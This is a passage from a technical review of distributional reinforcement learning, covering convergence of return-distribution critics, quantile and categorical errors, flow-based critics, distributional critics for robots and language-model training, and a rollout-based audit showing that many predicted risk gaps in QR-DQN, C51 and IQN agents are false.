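For a fixed policy, repeated exact updates converge to the return distribution that satisfies the equations in the first section. Suppose two critics start with different predictions and we update both for the same policy. Each update multiplies their predicted returns by the discount γ, which shrinks the Wasserstein distance between them by that factor. It then adds the same rewards to both, which leaves the distance unchanged, and mixes the predictions for the next states in the same proportions, which cannot increase the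 largest distance. The largest distance over all states and actions therefore falls to at most γ times its previous value at each update. If one critic is already correct, updates leave it unchanged, so the other must approach the correct distribution from any starting point. With a discount of 0.9, 50 updates reduce an initial error of 100 to about 0.5.

An update that shrinks distances in this way is called a contraction, and whether an update is one depends on how distance is measured. Bellemare and colleagues note that the same update is not a contraction in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which their cross-entropy loss minimises. Later, *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proved that C51's projected update is a contraction in the Cramér distance, which compares cumulative distribution functions. Dabney and colleagues also proved that the projected update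 for quantiles is a contraction when distance is measured by the largest difference between two quantile functions. These proofs cover exact updates on tables of states, not neural networks trained on samples.

The guarantee fails when the agent improves its policy as it learns. Suppose the collision probability at the kerb were one in 15, so that CROSS and WAIT both had a mean of 6. If we ignore discounting, a robot one step before the kerb predicts its return from the action it would choose at the kerb. A tiny error in one of the means can change that choice from WAIT to CROSS. The predicted mean hardly changes, but CVaR(0.1) drops from +4 to −30, and another tiny error can reverse the drop.

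Bellemare and colleagues prove the point with a two-state example. In the second state, the agent chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble on −0.99 or +1.01. If the critic places both outcomes of the gamble 0.02 too low, the agent prefers the certain 0, and one update turns the error of 0.02 into an error of 1 in the first state. When two actions have exactly the same mean, some tie-breaking rules make the predictions alternate forever. The means still converge to the right values, which explains why an agent that uses only the mean can perform well while its tail estimates fluctuate. One remedy that follows from the theory is to freeze the policy after training and keep training the critic for that policy alone.

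### Quantile fixed points that differ from the truth

Even with a fixed policy and unlimited data, bootstrapping can settle on the wrong distribution. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains this with a property called Bellman closedness. A set of statistics is Bellman closed if the agent can calculate them for the current state from the reward and the same statistics for the next states. The mean is Bellman closed, as is the mean together with the variance, but a finite set of quantiles is not, nor are the probabilities that C51 stores.

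For example, suppose a robot with a five-quantile critic finds a busy road with probability 0.4 and a quiet one with probability 0.6, and crosses in either case. A collision gives a return of −50 and a safe crossing gives +10. In one town, the collision probability is 0.29 on busy roads and 0.09 on quiet ones. In another, it is 0.12 on busy roads and zero on quiet ones. In both towns, the critic stores one atom at −50 for busy roads and none at −50 for quiet roads. Before the robot reaches the road, the overall collision probability is 17% in the first town and under 5% in the second, so the correct 0.1-quantile is −50 in the first and +10 in the second. Bootstrapping from the stored atoms instead gives a collision probability of 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% in both towns. Because this is below 10%, the critic puts all five atoms at +10 in both.

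Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, proved that the table version of the algorithm does converge, even when rewards have infinite variance. It may converge to a set of possible answers instead of a single one when, as with ten quantiles on CROSS, several values fit a quantile equally well. For m quantiles, they also bound the 1-Wasserstein distance between the learned distribution and the true one:

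distance ≤ (V_max − V_min) / (2m(1 − γ))

Here V_max and V_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards, each divided by 1 − γ. Using more quantiles can therefore bring the result arbitrarily close to the truth. But the bound is weak in practice. With rewards between −50 and +10 and a discount of 0.9, it equals 3,000/m, or 15 for 200 quantiles. Moving the whole 5% collision probability of CROSS from −50 to +10 would be an error of 0.05 × 60 = 3, and the bound rules out an error that large only with more than 1,000 quantiles. At a discount of 0.99, it would take more than 100,000.

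The bound covers the worst case, in which every step adds as much error as possible. If everything after the first k steps is deterministic, Rowland and colleagues multiply the bound by 1 − γᵏ. For k = 1 and a discount of 0.99, the bound becomes 100 times smaller. C51 doesn't get this reduction, because its projection keeps spreading probability out even when nothing random happens. They therefore suggest that quantiles may be better in mostly deterministic environments.

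Rowland and colleagues also give an example of how the errors arise. An agent moves at random between two states. At each step it earns 2 in the first state and −1 in the second, with a discount of 0.9. The highest possible return is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, which would require the agent to stay in the first state forever and so has probability zero. Yet with two quantiles, the algorithm assigns half the probability to exactly 20.

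The cause is a loop in the bootstrapping. The upper atom of the first state estimates the 0.75-quantile of the targets. If the agent stays in that state more than half the time, over a quarter of the target probability comes from this same atom, so the 0.75-quantile is the atom's own target. The atom's value then satisfies θ = 2 + 0.9θ, which gives θ = 20. With 100 quantiles, one atom is still at 20, but the rest of the distribution is close to the truth. The same loop can also make estimates too low. If a robot loses 1 at each step while it is stuck and usually stays stuck at the next step, a two-quantile critic predicts −10 for the worst half of outcomes, which is the return if the robot never gets free.

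### Crossing quantiles

QR-DQN's loss doesn't force the estimate at 0.1 to be lower than the estimate at 0.3. The network learns them as separate outputs, and they can come out in the wrong order in states the agent has seldom visited. The order doesn't affect the mean, but it can affect CVaR. If the five outputs for an action were +4, −50, +10, +10 and +10, a program that read the first one as the worst fifth of outcomes would report a CVaR(0.2) of +4, whereas sorting the outputs first would give −50.

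Sorting makes the outputs a valid set of quantiles but does not make them accurate, and frequent crossings may mean that the critic has not learned the state well. Some networks are designed to prevent crossing. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) describes a 2020 method by Zhou and colleagues as enforcing the correct order. *Flow Models for Unbounded and Geometry-Aware Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Alami, Kaddah and colleagues, 2025) says that the method reduces crossing but crossing can still occur. Because the two papers disagree, a developer should count crossings in the trained network instead of relying on the design.

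### The Huber loss and the collapse of the spread

The slope of the quantile loss does not shrink as an estimate approaches its target, which can make training unstable. QR-DQN and IQN therefore usually use a quantile Huber loss, which applies squared error to errors smaller than a threshold κ and absolute error to larger ones. It keeps the quantile loss's weights for overestimates and underestimates. In the 2017 Atari tests, the change raised QR-DQN's median score from 199% of the human baseline to 211%. *A Robust Quantile Huber Loss With Interpretable Parameter Adjustment* (2024) notes that several later methods kept κ at 1 without examining its effect.

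The value that minimises the Huber version is no longer a quantile, and its distance from the quantile depends on the scale of the rewards. For CROSS, the true 0.01-quantile is −50. With κ = 1, the estimate settles at −49.8, which is close enough. But if the designer first divides all rewards by 50, the possible returns become −1 and +0.2, and most of the errors fall in the squared part of the loss. The estimate then settles at the equivalent of about −40, so rescaling the rewards makes the collision look a fifth less severe.

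Bootstrapping makes the error worse, because each update treats the previous estimates as possible returns. Consider a final coin toss that pays +1 or −1, preceded by several steps with no reward or discount. A critic with two atoms estimates the quantiles at 0.25 and 0.75, which are −1 and +1 at every step. If it used squared errors with the same weights, it would learn expectiles, which relate to the mean as quantiles relate to the median. Its estimates would be ±0.5 at the coin toss, ±0.25 one step earlier and ±0.125 the step before that. With a Huber loss and a threshold of 1, they would be ±0.67, ±0.33 and ±0.17. In both cases the mean is correctly zero, but the spread shrinks toward zero at earlier steps.

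*Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* demonstrated this collapse for expectiles in a chain of 15 states and found that the Huber loss also distorts the learned distribution. The paper's solution is called imputation. Before each update, the agent finds a set of possible returns whose statistics match the stored ones, then applies the reward and discount to those returns. In the coin example, the agent would recover ±1 from the stored ±0.5 and so calculate ±0.5 again for the previous step. Imputation greatly reduced the errors for both expectiles and Huber quantiles, but it requires solving an optimisation problem for each target.

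Jullien and colleagues found that distributions learned with the Huber loss rapidly collapse to their mean, according to Alami and colleagues. Jullien's group proposed training expectiles and quantiles together. According to *Quantile Q-Learning*, this method provably converges to the true distribution as the number of both grows without limit. *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it needs extra network outputs and losses to tie the two together. Alami and colleagues use a continuous curve instead of atoms.

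The collapse is particularly dangerous for a cautious agent because it makes every action look safe. A developer can check for it by fixing the policy and comparing the predicted spread just before a known gamble with the spread a few steps earlier. Discounting should reduce the earlier spread by a known factor, and any further loss comes from the training method.

### Why scores improve when only the mean is used

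Distributional agents have played well despite these errors. In the 2018 comparison on the 57 Atari games, QR-DQN's mean score was 864% of the human baseline and IQN's was 1,019%, both above C51's. All three agents chose actions using only the mean of the learned return distribution.

Quantile methods can estimate the mean return more accurately than methods that learn only the mean, even without neural networks. In *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation*, Rowland, Tang and colleagues (2023) compared the table version of the quantile method with ordinary temporal-difference learning, which updates a single average. They built nine small environments, combining three kinds of transitions with three kinds of rewards, and ran each method 1,000 times. The average of 128 learned quantiles was a more accurate estimate of the mean return wherever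 the transitions were random, even if the rewards were not. Ordinary learning was far better in the fully deterministic environment.

This happens because quantile updates are limited in size. Suppose an ordinary learner with a learning rate of 0.1 has correctly estimated the mean of CROSS as 7. A single collision moves its estimate to 7 + 0.1 × (−50 − 7) = 1.3, well below WAIT's value of 6. Each quantile estimate can move by at most 0.1 in one update, so their average stays near 7. This average has a small permanent error, because finitely many quantiles don't average exactly to the mean. Rowland and colleagues found that a few tens of quantiles were usually enough to make this error unimportant. But their finding concerns the mean, and sixteen quantiles would miss a disaster that has a 3% chance of happening.

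They also tested whether bounded updates fully explained the benefit. In a variant, each quantile learned from the reward plus the average prediction for the next state, so the estimates covered only one step of randomness. Its updates were also bounded, but it was generally less accurate than the full method and, in several random environments, less accurate than ordinary learning. Near the final values, its updates often had several times the variance of the full method's. Learning the distribution of the whole return therefore seems to help in itself.

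This cannot explain C51's success. Rowland and colleagues cite earlier work in which categorical learning often estimated the mean exactly as ordinary learning does, so its benefits probably come from how it trains a neural network. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that the extra predictions help the network learn, but the IQN experiments only partly support this. Dabney and colleagues varied the number of sampled levels on six games and found that more levels made early learning much faster. But an agent with one level per update, which they had expected to perform about as well as DQN, eventually scored about three times as high as DQN. Bellemare and colleagues also suggest that gradient training averages over the unstable predictions of a changing policy, which keeps the agent's behaviour steadier.

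The difference in accuracy between bins and quantiles can affect decisions even when an agent isn't cautious and compares only mean returns. C51 learns the mean exactly if all returns lie within its range, while quantile methods generally learn it only approximately. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two actions whose rewards have long tails. C51 chose the worse action because some returns were outside its range, and the quantile method chose it because its atoms missed part of the tail. An agent using expectiles with imputation chose the better action, since one of the expectiles is the mean.

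### Histograms that encode only an average

Some agents have the same kind of output and cross-entropy loss as C51 but do not learn a return distribution. They use the histogram to predict an average, because networks often learn classification more easily than regression. C51 builds its training target by moving every atom of the next state's distribution, whereas these agents first reduce the next state's histogram to its mean v, then calculate the single number r + γv.

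Two methods are commonly used to turn this number into a target. A two-hot target divides the probability between the two nearest atoms, as in C51's projection, so a value of 2.8 becomes 20% at 2 and 80% at 3. An HL-Gauss target spreads the probability over several atoms with a bell curve centred on the number. The designer chooses the width of that curve, so the width contains no information about risk.

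Rowland and colleagues describe two-hot learning as a one-step version of categorical distributional learning. The average of many targets reflects any variation in the reward or the next state, but it loses all randomness after the first step because v has already averaged it.

This can reverse a cautious robot's decision. Suppose crossing takes two steps, nothing random happens until the robot is in the middle of the road, and there is no discount. The mean return from the middle of the road is 7, so at the kerb a two-hot critic with atoms at the integers puts all the probability of CROSS at +7. The two outcomes of WAIT become distinct after one step, so the same critic correctly puts its probability at +8 and +4. CVaR(0.1) is +7 for CROSS and +4 for WAIT. The robot crosses at every level of caution, although crossing has a one-in-20 chance of a collision that its histogram doesn't show.

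Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested an early relative of these methods, a two-atom version of C51 whose target probabilities encoded only the average of the updated distribution. It still outperformed DQN in three of five games. So neither the shape of the output nor a good score shows whether an agent has learned a return distribution. To find out, a developer has to read the code that builds the target and check whether it takes the mean of the next state's distribution before or after adding the reward.

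## Distributions with several peaks, and critics for large models

When an agent may either succeed or fail, the returns can form separate peaks, which many models merge. A critic that learns from whole distributions can therefore still blur the outcomes that matter most.

### Why one bell curve is not enough

For CROSS, an average-only critic predicts 7, a return that never occurs, and a bell-curve critic adds only the variance of 171. A lottery that returns +4 with probability 0.95 and +64 with probability 0.05 has the same mean and variance, so the bell-curve critic can't distinguish the lottery's rare jackpot from CROSS's rare disaster. It would put CVaR(0.1) at −16 for both, when the true values are +4 for the lottery and −20 for CROSS.

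A Gaussian mixture adds up several bell curves, each with its own weight, centre and width. Two narrow curves with weights of 0.95 and 0.05 describe CROSS almost exactly. The Bellman update multiplies each centre and width by the discount and adds the reward to the centre. But the number of curves grows. If there are three possible next states with two curves each, the target has six. The critic must then reduce these to the number of curves its network can output, which can merge peaks again.

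Alami and colleagues use the cumulative distribution function of a mixture of bell curves to transform random noise into returns. Their network outputs the weights, centres and widths of the curves. Where the function is flat, many noise values produce nearly the same return. The return peaks therefore come from the gaps between the curves, and a developer would be wrong to read the centres as likely returns. The network also learns the range of returns for each state and action, so the designer does not have to preset it. At the end of an episode, the method replaces the exact reward with a narrow bell curve whose width the designer chooses, so the width of a learned peak partly reflects that choice. On a five-game Atari benchmark, the method outperformed methods that learn probability densities and was competitive with quantile methods.

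### What a flow is

Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Value Flows*, represent returns with a flow, which moves random points until their distribution matches that of the returns. Sampling one return takes four steps:

1. Draw a noise value ε from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and set z = ε.
2. Feed z, the flow time t (initially 0), the state and the action into a network that outputs a velocity v.
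3. Add 0.1v to z and 0.1 to t.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until t reaches 1. The final z is the sampled return.

Flow time is internal to the calculation and unrelated to the steps of the episode.

If the true returns were available, training would be simple. Each step would draw a return x, a noise value ε and a random t, and take the point tx + (1 − t)ε on the straight line from ε to x. The network would be trained to output the velocity along that line, x − ε, at that point. For CROSS, 95% of these lines lead to +10 and 5% to −50. At t = 0, lines to both returns start from the same points, so the network learns the average velocity, 7 − ε. As t increases, the two groups of lines separate, and the network can learn a different velocity for each. Since the paths of an exact flow cannot cross on a number line, the flow takes the lowest 5% of noise values to −50 and the rest to +10.

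A flow that takes only ten steps can lose the smaller peak, even with a perfectly trained network. On the unscaled returns of CROSS, the first step moves almost every point to the +10 side before the paths divide. The flow then samples a collision about once in 3,000 draws instead of once in 20. If the designer first divides all rewards by 50, the flow samples a collision about once in 25 draws with ten steps.

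Dong and colleagues tried between one and 30 steps on two simulated robot tasks. On one of them, a puzzle, the success rate was close to zero with one or two steps, and using more than ten made little difference. But their agent chose actions by mean return, so this does not show that ten steps are enough to estimate a tail.

### Training a flow with Bellman targets

An agent that learns from single transitions has to bootstrap its returns. It runs an older copy of the flow in the next state to sample a return z′, then uses r + γz′ in place of x. For WAIT, with a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.8, a sampled next return of +10 gives a target of +8. If the noise is −1 and t is 0.5, the training point is 3.5 and the target velocity is 9.

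Dong and colleagues use this only as a secondary loss. Their main loss takes an intermediate point z on a path in the next state and trains the current state's velocity at r + γz to equal the next state's velocity at z. They justify this main loss with the contraction argument from the previous section.

However, the argument applies at every flow time, including the start. If the points already had the return distribution at t = 0, none would need to move and every velocity would be zero. The sampler actually starts from standard noise, so zero velocities would make it output that noise. Dong and colleagues warn that the main loss can produce zero velocities, and an agent trained with that loss alone performed very badly on some tasks. The secondary loss ties the final samples to bootstrapped returns, but an agent trained with it alone almost never succeeded on two test tasks.

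The main loss also omits a factor of γ. Discounting shortens every path, so the copied velocity should shrink in the same proportion. When γ is 0.99, leaving it out causes a 1% error at each bootstrapping step.

### Reading the mean, the variance and the tail

To estimate CVaR(0.1), a program can sample many returns, sort them and average the lowest tenth. Estimating the mean takes less computation. The initial velocity equals the mean minus the noise, so averaging that velocity over many noise draws gives the mean without running the flow.

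Dong and colleagues suggest that a single draw can be enough. But with separate draws for the two actions, the estimates would be 7 − ε for CROSS and 6 − ε′ for WAIT, so WAIT would wrongly rank above CROSS about a quarter of the time. Adding the noise back to each estimate removes this error.

To estimate the variance, the method measures how much the final return changes per unit of starting noise. A second equation, solved alongside the flow, gives this slope, and the variance estimate is the average squared slope. The estimate is exact if the returns follow a bell curve, but it fails when there are two peaks. For CROSS, the slope is almost zero except where the paths divide. If the return jumps from −50 to +10 over a noise interval of width 0.1, the slope there is 600 and the average squared slope is about 3,700, but the true variance is 171. A single draw would miss the interval 99% of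 the time and give an estimate close to zero.

This does limited harm in Value Flows, which uses the estimate only to give uncertain transitions up to twice the training weight of others. A developer who wants to measure risk should calculate the variance from sampled returns instead.

### Comparing the peaks with real returns

Dong and colleagues tested whether the learned peaks were real in a simulated task where a robot arm closes a window and a drawer and presses buttons to lock and unlock them. They made a histogram of the true returns from 5,000 good and bad attempts by a trained agent, and compared it with 5,000 returns sampled from each of three critics: Value Flows, C51 and CODAC. CODAC is a quantile method that deliberately makes pessimistic predictions.

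Value Flows produced a smooth histogram that resembled the true one. C51 produced several noisy peaks and CODAC only one. The 1-Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true histograms was about a third as large for Value Flows as for the better of the other two.

This is good evidence that a flow can keep peaks apart, but it comes from one task. CODAC's single peak may be due to its pessimism rather than its quantiles. The histograms also pool many situations, so errors in one state can cancel errors in another, which only a state-by-state audit would reveal. The number of peaks also didn't predict success at the task. CODAC succeeded in 85% of attempts, Value Flows in 97% and C51 in 2%.

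### Control results and computing cost

The main control experiments trained agents on fixed datasets. The table gives success rates, in per cent, averaged over five tasks in each group. FQL is a comparable method whose critic predicts only the average return.

| Task group | Value Flows | CODAC | IQN | C51 | FQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving two cubes | 69 | 61 | 42 | 2 | 29 |
| Moving three cubes | 14 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
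| 3×3 button puzzle | 87 | 20 | 15 | 1 | 30 |
| 4×4 button puzzle | 27 | 20 | 27 | 0 | 17 |
| Window, drawer and other objects | 59 | 55 | 40 | 4 | 56 |

Value Flows was the best method or close to it in nine of the 11 groups of tasks, counting those with camera images. It did less well when agents then practised in the environment. On four of six tasks, a method whose critic learns only the average return finished ahead of it, and on a fifth the best such method tied with it. In the 4×4 puzzle, one of these methods reached 100% and Value Flows reached 51%.

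All these agents chose actions by their mean return. In the fixed-data experiments, Value Flows sampled 16 candidate actions and took the one with the highest mean return. Dong and colleagues tested cautious choice only in a problem with 11 states, where an agent decides when to replace an ageing machine. When choosing by CVaR(0.1), Value Flows and IQN each found the best policy after about 600 training steps, while C51 had not found it after 5,000.

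Training took up to six hours on one professional graphics card (an Nvidia A6000), or 16 hours with camera images. This was about as long as FQL took and half as long as IQN, which also needed much more memory. A cautious agent would need more computation at decision time. Comparing 16 actions by their means takes as few as 16 network evaluations, while sampling 100 returns for each action, with ten steps per sample, takes 16,000. Hardware can run the samples in parallel, but the ten steps must run in order.

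### A binned critic for household and factory robots

The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses a simpler distributional critic at a much larger scale. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The critic, a separate network with 670 million parameters, predicts how the attempt will end.

The reward is −1 for each step, 0 on success and a large penalty on failure. The return of a successful attempt is therefore minus the number of steps remaining. The designers scale returns for each task to lie between −1 and 0, divide this range into 201 bins, and train the critic with cross-entropy on the observed return of each recorded attempt. They use no discounting or bootstrapping.

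This avoids the errors that accumulate through bootstrapping, and the bins hold a real return distribution, unlike the two-hot targets in the previous section. If half the recorded attempts from similar situations failed, the distribution should put about half its probability on failure. But the records mix human demonstrations, attempts by older policies and attempts that an operator rescued, so mistakes can look safer than they are, as they did for the supervised robot at the kerb.

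The system uses only the mean of this distribution. It compares the mean before and after a short stretch of movement, adds the rewards in between, and labels the movement positive if the gain exceeds a threshold. The policy trains on all the data with the label as an extra input, and always receives the positive label when it runs. Because the system uses only the mean, it rates an even chance of quick success at −0.2 or failure at −1 as equal to a slow but certain success at −0.6.

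Practice on real robots more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate for making espresso and folding varied laundry. Success rates were above 90% on every main task except varied laundry. One system made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. On a test that required a T-shirt's collar to face up, two rounds of 600 attempts raised the success rate to 97%. Amin and colleagues compared different ways of training the policy from the critic, but the comparisons do not show whether a critic that predicted only averages would have done as well.

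### Critics for language models with noisy rewards

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes an answer, which a program or another model then scores, and a critic predicts that score at each token (a word or part of a word). The scores are often wrong. *DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) uses a distributional critic to make training less sensitive to these errors. The critic has three output heads that each predict 200 quantiles, and it averages their predictions.

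The training signal for the policy is the advantage, which measures how much better things went than the critic expected. DVPO calculates it separately for each quantile j:

Aⱼ(t) = r + γVⱼ(t+1) − Vⱼ(t) + γλAⱼ(t+1)

Here Vⱼ is the critic's jth quantile, and λ controls the weight of later prediction errors. DVPO averages the 200 advantages into one number for the policy update. Since the formula only adds terms and multiplies them by constants, this average equals the advantage the ordinary formula would give for the mean of the critic's distribution. The policy update therefore depends only on the mean, and the distribution's shape can help only by changing how the critic learns that mean.

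DVPO also reshapes the tails during training. It penalises the critic if the lowest tenth of its quantiles is more spread out than the target, or if the highest tenth is less spread out. Another penalty applies only when the predicted mean is too low. This makes sense if very low scores are mostly mistakes by the scorer. At the kerb, however, the low returns are the collisions, and narrowing the lower tail could hide them.

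*DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the quantiles with a flow. It draws 50 samples for each token, sorts them to serve as quantiles, and calculates advantages in the same way. If it also averages them as in DVPO, the policy again depends only on the mean. Extra losses control the tails and encourage straight paths.

Both groups trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on labels chosen by a majority vote among five of its own answers. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over seven mathematics and science tests. PPO is a standard training method whose critic predicts only the average return. GRPO has no critic and compares each answer with other answers to the same question.

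| Method | Trained on science | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| GRPO | 35.8 | 35.3 |
| PPO | 37.3 | 34.7 |
| DVPO | 39.6 | 39.7 |
| DFPO | 40.3 | 39.3 |

The flow did slightly better than the quantiles after training on science and slightly worse after training on mathematics, so its extra complexity brought no clear gain. In customer dialogues, the main benefit was stability. After 1,000 training steps with a noisy scorer, PPO's average had fallen from 86% to 62% and GRPO's to 28%, while DFPO's had risen to 87%.

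The ablations suggest that the distribution itself contributes less than these scores imply. DVPO without its tail controls averaged 36.4% after training on science, below PPO. About half the gap between this version and full DVPO comes from AIME24, a test with only 30 problems.

DFPO worked best with a single flow step, averaging 40.3%, compared with 38.3% for five steps and 39.5% for 20. In a standard flow, the initial velocity is the mean minus the starting noise. A single step adds this velocity to the noise, so every sample equals the mean and the peaks disappear. DFPO's straight-path loss may preserve some spread, but another of its losses pulls the flow towards the mean. Zhu and colleagues describe the single step as an approximation of the overall expectation that filters out noise. The single-step version may therefore perform best because its average is steadier, with little help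 from separate peaks.

### Planning with learned distributions

A language model can also use return distributions while it plans. *PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) has a language model search a tree of possible actions and stores a set of quantiles for each action. All the quantiles start at the probability the model gives to the action's text, and quantile regression then updates them using rewards from the environment.

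By default, the search ranks actions by the mean of the quantiles plus a bonus for unfamiliar states, so the distribution's shape doesn't directly affect the ranking. An optional score adds the gap between the 0.9- and 0.1-quantiles. This favors a wide spread, which encourages exploration but is the opposite of caution. The gap can also fail to reflect a rare disaster. For CROSS, both quantiles are +10, so the gap is zero, while for WAIT it is 4.

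### Two meanings of mode collapse

Researchers use "mode collapse" for two different failures. A critic can merge real peaks, as when it predicts +7 for CROSS although the robot sometimes arrives and sometimes crashes. A policy can also stop producing some outcomes. If a robot had two equally good routes but always took one, an accurate critic would omit the other from its predictions for that policy. Rollouts can show which failure occurred, because they still contain both outcomes when only the critic has collapsed.

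Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a policy can collapse even with perfect exploration. They consider a policy that chooses directly among final outcomes by a softmax over scores and follows the exact gradient of expected return. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i and aᵢ its reward minus the current average reward. Then:

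d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Suppose two routes each earn +10 and a third earns nothing, and the robot takes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average reward is 8, so both good routes have an advantage of 2. The log-ratio of the first route's probability to the second's grows at a rate of 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4, only because the robot already takes the first route more often. As the robot takes the third route less often, the average reward approaches 10 and the advantage of both good routes shrinks towards zero, so the log-ratio keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

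Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, but under their equation the probabilities do not change if every outcome has exactly the same reward, because all advantages are then zero. They also say that bonuses for randomness only oppose the collapse, but a bonus for randomness over outcomes changes the objective so that the best policy gives equally good outcomes equal probability. In practice, bonuses for randomness usually apply to actions, which favours outcomes that the agent can reach in many ways. In a grid where 35 paths led to one goal and seven to another with the same reward, GRPO with a bonus for randomness over actions still ended up choosing the first goal almost every time.

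Their remedy divides each outcome's reward by its frequency among a group of sampled attempts. This removes the advantage that common outcomes have, so the policy can settle where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. They tested it on problems with many valid answers and measured the share of those answers that a trained language model found. The share rose from 16% with GRPO to 44% for inferring causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for reconstructing 3D structures, and from 10% to 61% for finding logical rules. In one drug-design test, the method found 7,371 distinct high-scoring molecules, while an established method found 5,695.

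The remedy needs outcomes the program can count and rewards that come only at the end. It does not directly apply to methods that train a policy through a learned critic. It is also a poor fit for a cautious robot, because it makes the probability of choosing a route proportional to the route's return. If three routes earned 10, 10 and 5, the robot would take the worst one a fifth of the time. The rule also fails for a collision with a return of −50, since a probability cannot be negative.

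## Checking whether the reported risks are real

A critic can produce distinct peaks and a plausible lower tail and still be wrong about the risk of a particular action. The comparison by Dong and colleagues in the previous section pooled many situations, which can hide such errors. A stricter test is to return to a single state many times, try each action, and compare the results with the prediction. Prasad ran this test on QR-DQN, C51 and IQN in July 2026 and found that most of their largest predicted risk differences were false.

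### Restarting from saved states

The test needs a simulator that can save its full state and resume from it. Prasad's version has five steps:

1. Run the trained agent and collect 2,000 different states. In each one, calculate the excess Wasserstein gap between the predicted return distributions of the two actions with the highest means, and rank the states by this gap.
2. Choose seven states from each of seven bands of the ranking, from the top 0.5% to the bottom half. This gives 49 states per agent, with most of them near the top.
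3. For each chosen state, load a saved copy of the simulator, give it a new random seed and force one of the two actions.
4. Let the agent's policy choose every later action until the episode ends or 1,000 steps have passed, and record the discounted return. Do this 2,000 times for each action.
5. Calculate the gap between the two sets of recorded returns and compare it with the predicted gap.

Forcing 2,000 crossings at the kerb would produce about 100 collisions. The estimated collision rate would usually fall between 4% and 6%, and the estimate of CVaR(0.1), whose true value is −20, would have a standard error of about 3. With 200 crossings, the standard error would be about 9. Even 2,000 crossings are too few to measure the risk of very rare disasters. If one crossing in 10,000 ended in a collision, a sample of that size would contain no collisions about four times in five.

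Two moments can look the same to the agent even when the simulator's hidden state differs, as in the Pong example in the first section. A critic that cannot tell them apart should predict a mixture of their returns. Prasad therefore saved up to 16 copies of each state from different visits and measured how much the average return varied between copies.

### What the gap measures

The audit ranks states by the excess Wasserstein gap from the first section, because caution can change a decision only where this gap is positive. To derive its formula, draw the quantile functions of both actions on one graph. Let A be the area between the curves where CROSS is higher, and B the area where WAIT is higher. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the total area, A + B. The mean is the average of the quantiles, so the means differ by |A − B|. Subtracting one from the other gives:

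gap = A + B − |A − B| = 2 × min(A, B)

For the robot, A is 3.7 and B is 2.7, so the distance is 6.4 and the difference in means is 1.0. Subtracting the difference in means from the distance gives a gap of 5.4, the same as before.

This measure does not detect errors that affect both actions equally. If a critic overestimated every return by 5, the gap would still be 5.4 and the robot would still rank the actions correctly. But a rule such as "never act if CVaR is below zero" could allow an action it should block.

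The gap also doesn't show which action is safer, so the audit needs to check that separately. A critic that swapped the predictions for CROSS and WAIT would have the same gap of 5.4 but would recommend the wrong action.

Prasad treats each predicted gap as a claim about risk and applies two tests to it:

- **Refutation** checks whether the predicted gap is too large. The program resamples the recorded returns many times, recalculates the gap each time, and refutes the claim if the predicted gap is above the 97.5th percentile of the results.
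- **Confirmation** checks whether the rollouts show any real gap. The program splits the rollouts of a single action into two halves, so any gap between the halves is due to chance. It confirms the claim if the gap between the two actions is larger than chance would explain.

Sometimes a small claim is neither refuted nor confirmed. Because the audit runs hundreds of tests, Prasad adjusts them so that at most about a tenth of the positive results should be false alarms.

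Refuting a claim does not prove that there is no risk. Even a perfectly trained critic with 51 quantiles gives CROSS a collision probability of 3/51 (about 5.9%) instead of 5%, which raises the gap from 5.4 to 6.35. A tester should reduce the rollouts to the same 51 quantiles before comparing, because this rounding error can otherwise make the critic's claim look false.

### Two mistakes that produce a wrong audit

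Prasad made two mistakes in earlier versions of the audit, and each led to a convincing but wrong result. One was copying the simulator along with its random number generator, so every rollout from a saved state replayed the same future. At the kerb, about 19 in 20 saved states would then show 2,000 safe crossings out of 2,000, and a correct prediction of a 5% risk would look false. Prasad's first audit concluded that all the predicted risk was false. The program gave no error, and the mistake was found only because a game with random events was behaving deterministically.

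The other mistake was to ignore the noise in the gap. Two sets of rollouts from the same action never match exactly, and because the gap cannot be negative, the chance differences do not average out to zero. Prasad measured the effect in a game state where returns had a standard deviation of about 2.3. With 200 rollouts in each set, the average gap was about 0.07, and one in 20 was above about 0.22. The second audit had used a fixed threshold of 0.05, so noise alone led it to confirm two-thirds of the claims.

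The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, so it is about a third as large with 2,000 rollouts as with 200. In the final audit, the median gap needed for confirmation was 0.07.

### The results of the audit

Prasad audited 33 agents on three games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Each game had five QR-DQN agents, three C51 agents and three IQN agents. Returns in these games vary because some objects appear at random and the game repeats the agent's previous action a tenth of the time. The table shows the percentage of claims that the rollouts refuted.

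| Algorithm | Predicted gaps | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | Top 2% of ranking | 84 | 84 | 66 |
| QR-DQN | Rest | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| C51 | Top 2% of ranking | 81 | 95 | 57 |
| C51 | Rest | 10 | 16 | 5 |
| IQN | Top 2% of ranking | 64 | 79 | 40 |
| IQN | Rest | 7 | 7 | 8 |

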